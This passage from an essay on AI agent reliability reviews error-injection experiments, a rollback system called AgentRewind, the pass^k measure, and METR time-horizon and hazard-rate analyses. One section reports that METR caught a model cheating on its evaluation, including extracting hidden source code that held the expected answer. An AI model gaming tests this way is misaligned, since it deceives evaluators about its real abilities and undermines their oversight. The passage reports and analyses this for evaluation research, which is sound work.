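The closest follow-up from 2026 separates the two abilities more clearly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a series of up to 400 records. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two numbers, report whether it had seen the code before, and write down how many records it had processed. It made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps on each of two computers.

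Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier lines, at about the hundredth record. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, although the lines above still showed the right count and the jump was visible in the context. When a reminder of the true count came before each new record, the model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

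A model that counts correctly from the wrong number makes no further errors as measured by turn accuracy, but by Frankfurt's standard it has left its course and is not returning to it. The model could use the right count when a reminder supplied it, which matches the evidence on external feedback. However, Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, and Serval switched its reasoning off. The experiment therefore does not show whether newer models self-condition, or whether a reasoning model would have noticed the jump.

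Serval's other results also cast doubt on a constant error rate. The model's error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to about 1.1% afterwards, while its accuracy at copying and adding showed no clear change. Part of the rise came from codes it had last seen much earlier, and part came from new codes it wrongly reported as repeats. An agent may therefore stay accurate at one part of a task while getting worse at another. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the count wrong in every run, so even a skill that looks perfectly reliable can depend on what else is in the context.

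Those who think self-correction is guidance can reply that ignoring old answers is sometimes the right way to correct them. If a reasoning model recalculates the whole sum from the list of words, it reaches the right total whatever it said before. Similarly, a ship's navigator who takes a fresh position from the stars each night does not need to find the mistake in yesterday's log. Frankfurt requires behaviour to return to a workable course, and a fresh calculation can do that.

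This reply works when an error changes nothing outside the context, as with a wrong total in the running-sum task. But if the navigator's mistake has already taken the ship into shallow water, working out the ship's position again is only the first step in correcting it. Likewise, if an agent has edited the wrong document, carrying out every later step perfectly won't repair that document, because the agent first has to find out what it did.

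### Returning to an earlier state

Another approach is to undo an error's effects by returning to a point before it happened. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the context and the agent's working files each time the harness runs the model. If the agent decides it is stuck, it can ask for a list of saved points, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It restores earlier tool results from a log instead of running the calls again, so an earlier email, for example, would not go out twice.

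Zhuang and colleagues tested it on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that they built for the purpose. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one the work does not meet. The run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

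| Strategy after a failed check | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Start again with a record of earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Continue, with a safety check before each action | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Return to a chosen earlier point (AgentRewind) | 87.8 | 51.2 |

The gain over continuing is clear for both models, but for GPT-5.4 mini the advantage over starting again could be due to chance. In a more direct comparison, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and gave the agent another try from the same state. It completed 8% of the tasks when it could only continue and 30% when it could also go back.

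In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay that way. It repaired the library but then ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the faulty files with valid ones. When it could not rewind, it made new faulty files, but their contents did not match the originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repairs, and used the right setting.

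MettleBench suits this method well because many of its tasks involve operations that the agent's ordinary tools cannot undo. The benefit was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of command-line tasks, where the method raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, while starting again lowered it to 70.8%.

Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These results are for GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

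| Working files | Failed attempt in the context | Note about the failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Removed | Added | 87.8% |
| Restored | Kept | Added | 65.9% |
| Restored | Removed | None | 51.2% |
| Left as they were | Removed | Added | 43.9% |
| Left as they were | Kept | None (ordinary continuation) | 62.2% |

This is some of the best evidence on the difference between ignoring errors and correcting them. The agent did best when the system restored its files, removed the full record of the failed attempt from its context, and gave it a short account of the error. Keeping the full record in the context removed most of the benefit, as expected from self-conditioning, although a long record of discarded work could confuse an agent in other ways. The agent did worse than if it had continued when the system removed the failed attempt from the context but left its effects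 in the files. It also did worse when the system restored everything but gave it no note, presumably because it repeated some of its mistakes.

The system can restore files in the agent's working folder, but it cannot take back a network request, reverse a change in an outside service, or reset a program running elsewhere. If the agent has changed a local copy of the competition rules and sent entrants the wrong closing date, the system can restore the rules, but the agent will have to write to the entrants again. In the three-state model, rolling back speeds recovery while an error is still reversible, but it cannot rescue a run that has permanently failed.

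Going back also leaves some causes of failure in place. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. A note about the failure might have prevented some of these repeated mistakes, but the researchers did not rerun the agents to check.

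The agent in these experiments decided whether to go back, how far to go, and what to remember, all of which look like guidance. But it made these decisions after a checking program had reported that its work was wrong and described the problem. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to show that a run has stalled. If an agent received last year's rules from a tool and had no reason to doubt them, it could go back, but nothing would indicate that it needed to.

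## Whether success is repeatable

An agent that completes a task once may have been lucky, so under Shepherd's account we need to know whether it could do so again. Imagine two agents that each succeed in half of their runs on the same set of tasks. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run. If we run each task twice and count only the tasks solved both times, the first agent scores 50% and the second scores 25% on average.

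This measure is called pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed. It comes from tau-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024 for agents that use tools while dealing with a user. If *p* is an agent's chance of solving a particular task in one run, and the runs are independent, then:

pass^k = the average of *p*^*k* over all the tasks

| Agent | One run | Two runs | Four runs | Eight runs |
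|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

A tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 8 runs. Those runs form 28 pairs, and both runs succeed in 15 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. The estimate of pass^4 is 21%, because only 15 of the 70 groups of four contain no failure.

Over the whole set of tasks, both agents have a degree of control of 0.5 on Shepherd's measure. On individual tasks, the steady agent has full control over half and none over the rest, while the erratic agent has partial control over all of them. So success is dependable only for the steady agent, on the tasks it can do. The erratic agent is worth rerunning when it fails, because it may succeed on another try.

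Identical runs can also agree for a trivial reason. A tester can usually set a model to choose the most likely next word every time. The agent would then do nearly the same thing on every run, so it would look steady even if a small change to the task would have made it fail. Repeating the same task measures what Shepherd calls narrow control.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do, is based on the success rate of single runs. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in the paper that also compared failed runs by GPT-4 and o1. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has the agent attempt each task several times. The 50% time horizon is the time people take on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. The agent itself usually works for a much shorter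 time.

To make the prediction, METR fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

An agent with a 50% horizon could be steady, always solving the same half of the tasks at that length, or erratic, solving each task half the time. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a case between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each of the mixed tasks half the time, its pass^2 (the chance of succeeding on both of two attempts) would be 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/4), or about 42%.

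The same pattern appears more widely in METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. This is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that these agents are too unstable to be agents. But the runs may agree only in whether they succeed, since the final states of Kraishan's fault-free runs often differed.

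METR's estimates for recent models are high but imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the technology news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

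Cheating makes the figures even less certain. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
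|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The choice between them also affects how much control we attribute to the agent, because Shepherd measures success against a particular plan or goal. An agent that finds the hidden answer may have good control over passing the test but much less over doing the work the test was meant to require.

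### The 80% horizon

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for many uses. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on this standard does not measure reliable performance at all. An agent can guide its behaviour and still fail half the time, so the objection doesn't count against calling the behaviour guidance. But it is a good reason to look at results under a higher standard.

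| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | About 1/4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | About 1/11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | About 1/10 |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are from an older set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon of any model at the time, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

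These two horizons are less independent than they look because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the limits of its method. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that when the analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

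Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has to be shallow, which pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. So the gap in the table is probably real, but its size depends partly on the choice of curve.

Data for higher standards are scarcer still. METR estimated in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. Even a few broken tasks could ruin the result, because an agent cannot reach 99% success if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

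### Do agents have a half-life?

The shape of the curve might also show how an agent's control changes during a task. The shape depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the agent fails in the next stretch of the task given that it hasn't failed so far. This rate may fall because the agent has learned about the problem or corrected its early mistakes, or rise because errors are building up.

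Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant. An agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, and its half-life is its 50% horizon:

P(success) = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6.25% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon follows from the same formula:

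*t* ÷ *h* = ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had measured the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one quarter of the 50% horizon, which is reasonably close to a third. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

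A constant hazard rate is the compounding argument with task length measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in steps. Ord took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern, and that mixing tasks of different difficulty could do so for AI agents.

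Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which engineers and medical statisticians use for survival times:

P(success) = exp(−(*t* ÷ *s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. He read this as good news for long tasks, because it suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early stages. People seemed to benefit from this more than models did.

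With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. That is closer than Ord's figure of one third to the ratio from METR's curve for the recent Claude models, which is about 10%.

Ord accepted Hamilton's result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. He was persuaded because κ was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He also noted that one can learn little from the data about high reliability, since the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

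Hamilton cautioned that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data, and that his curve and METR's fitted about equally well. These analyses use METR's records of whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. They infer how an agent fares during a task by comparing its results on short tasks with its results on different, longer tasks.

### Easy and hard tasks

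Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of human time on easy tasks and a 60% chance on hard ones. These chances stay the same throughout a task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
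| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 49% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.1% | 22% | 10% |

The last column falls from 35% to 10%, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. It fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all of its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would conclude that the hazard falls.

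Zhao proves that this problem is general. Any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. If β is below 1, the hazard within each task could equally be falling or rising. β is below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the table above. A Weibull curve with κ below 1 is just as ambiguous. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

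### What repeated runs add

Zhao's solution is to run the same task several times. In the example, the chance of solving a two-hour task twice is 0.81² = 66% if it is easy and 0.16² = 3% if it is hard. The average is 34%, which is also the agent's success rate in a single run on four-hour tasks. The two rates match because, if the hazard is constant, two runs of two hours expose the agent to as much risk as one run of four hours.

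This would not be true if the hazard rose during a task. The second half of a four-hour task would then be more dangerous than the first, so one four-hour run would be riskier than two runs of two hours. If the hazard fell, the four-hour run would be safer. We can define the stretch as how many times longer a task must be for a single run to be as risky as two runs of the original task. The stretch is exactly 2 if the hazard is constant, less than 2 if it rises and more than 2 if it falls.

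Zhao estimated this from METR's published individual runs. Runs launched together may share faults in the test equipment, which would make them agree too often. The safest estimates therefore come from comparing runs in different batches. The table gives these estimates for METR's newer task set, converted into the stretch.

| Model | Stretch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1.59 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
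| o3 | 1.38 | 1.16 to 1.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.17 to 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.43 | 1.21 to 1.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.21 to 2.07 |

All five estimates are below 2, and three of the intervals are entirely below it. On the older tasks, the intervals for all five leading models were entirely below 2. No model in either set had an interval entirely above 2 in the main analyses. So repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, and some evidence that it does not.

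An earlier analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao discusses, supports the same conclusion. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

The conclusion that the hazard does not fall within a task depends on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task in different batches are independent, apart from the difficulty they share.
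- The mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's form of curve is right for the overall success rate.
- A four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that carries on for another two hours.

The last assumption is doubtful, and it cannot be tested with METR's data because no task appears there at two lengths. A four-hour task may be harder than a shorter one from the first minute. If difficulty rises faster than human time from one task to the next, the stretch will be below 2 even if the agent's control doesn't deteriorate during any task.

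The result also depends on how METR estimated the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models in the newer set had an interval entirely below 2. But that restriction removes most of the longest tasks, because METR's January release of the newer set included measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Zhao also states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and takes responsibility for having checked it.

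A falling hazard would have been attractive evidence for guidance, because we would expect it from an agent that learns about its situation and gains control as it proceeds. But the curves that Hamilton and Ord discussed can't show whether agents gain or lose control during a task. Ord's original inference that agents recover badly is no more reliable, since a constant overall hazard could also hide different patterns within tasks.

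Experiments that follow a single task step by step, such as those by Serval and by Sinha and colleagues, can address this directly. Zhao suggests combining the two approaches. Researchers could stop the same task at several lengths, run each version repeatedly, and insert errors into some of the runs. This would help distinguish between initial difficulty, accumulated errors, and the agent's ability to recover.

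### When the circumstances change

Even perfect agreement between reruns would leave half of Shepherd's question open, which is whether the agent still succeeds when the circumstances differ.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws a similar distinction from the engineering of safety-critical systems. It divides reliability into four parts: consistency (whether the system behaves the same way under identical conditions), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail), and safety (how bad its failures are). Consistency corresponds roughly to narrow control and robustness to wide control. The paper argues that a more capable agent isn't necessarily more reliable, so testers have to measure reliability separately.

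*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced tools' names with synonymous ones, changing "calculate_distance_by_coords" to "calculate_separation_via_positions", for example. It also changed the tools' parameters and made the user's instructions vaguer or wordier. Models given supervised training increasingly came to depend on the names they had seen, while models trained by reinforcement learning kept their accuracy better. This fits Butlin's view that reinforcement learning makes a system sensitive to what its outputs achieve, though steadier accuracy could have other causes.

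*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) removes meaningful tool names, so an agent has to learn what each tool does by trying it. Each episode is a series of five tasks that depend on one another. With ordinary names, most agents completed all five in at least 60% of episodes, but they relied heavily on the names and explored little. Agents also searched exhaustively when the map they had made already showed the next step. The exhaustive searching is the more serious problem for the view that agents guide what they do, because they failed to use information they already had.

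Tools can also become unreliable while keeping their names. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that agents remained "highly fragile" when tools and their surroundings behaved unpredictably during a task, and that structured guidance and recovery strategies could raise their success rates substantially. In ToolMaze, temporary faults likewise reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's successes by more than a third, but they hardly affected DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wide control therefore differs a good deal even between models that do about equally well without faults.

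The kind of work can matter even more. METR reports in its January note that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its own tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI published in 2026 on their staff's use of agents. He concludes that agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He reads the chart for METR's tasks as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

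This comparison is rough because the models and the ways of judging success differ. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the work may need only a tenth of the time. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain, but his figures can't show how much of the rest comes from poor control and how much from work that is harder to specify.

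Averages like these also don't show whether an agent that succeeds at a task in one set of circumstances still succeeds at it in another, which is what matters most for Shepherd's account. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced the same ToolMaze tasks with and without a temporary fault, it could have solved anywhere from 26% to 49% of them in both conditions. At 26%, the fault would have made it fail about two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and it would have solved some other tasks only with the fault present. At 49%, it would have solved every task that it solved with the fault when the fault was absent too. To find out where in this range the share falls, testers would have to run each task several times in each condition and publish the results for each task.
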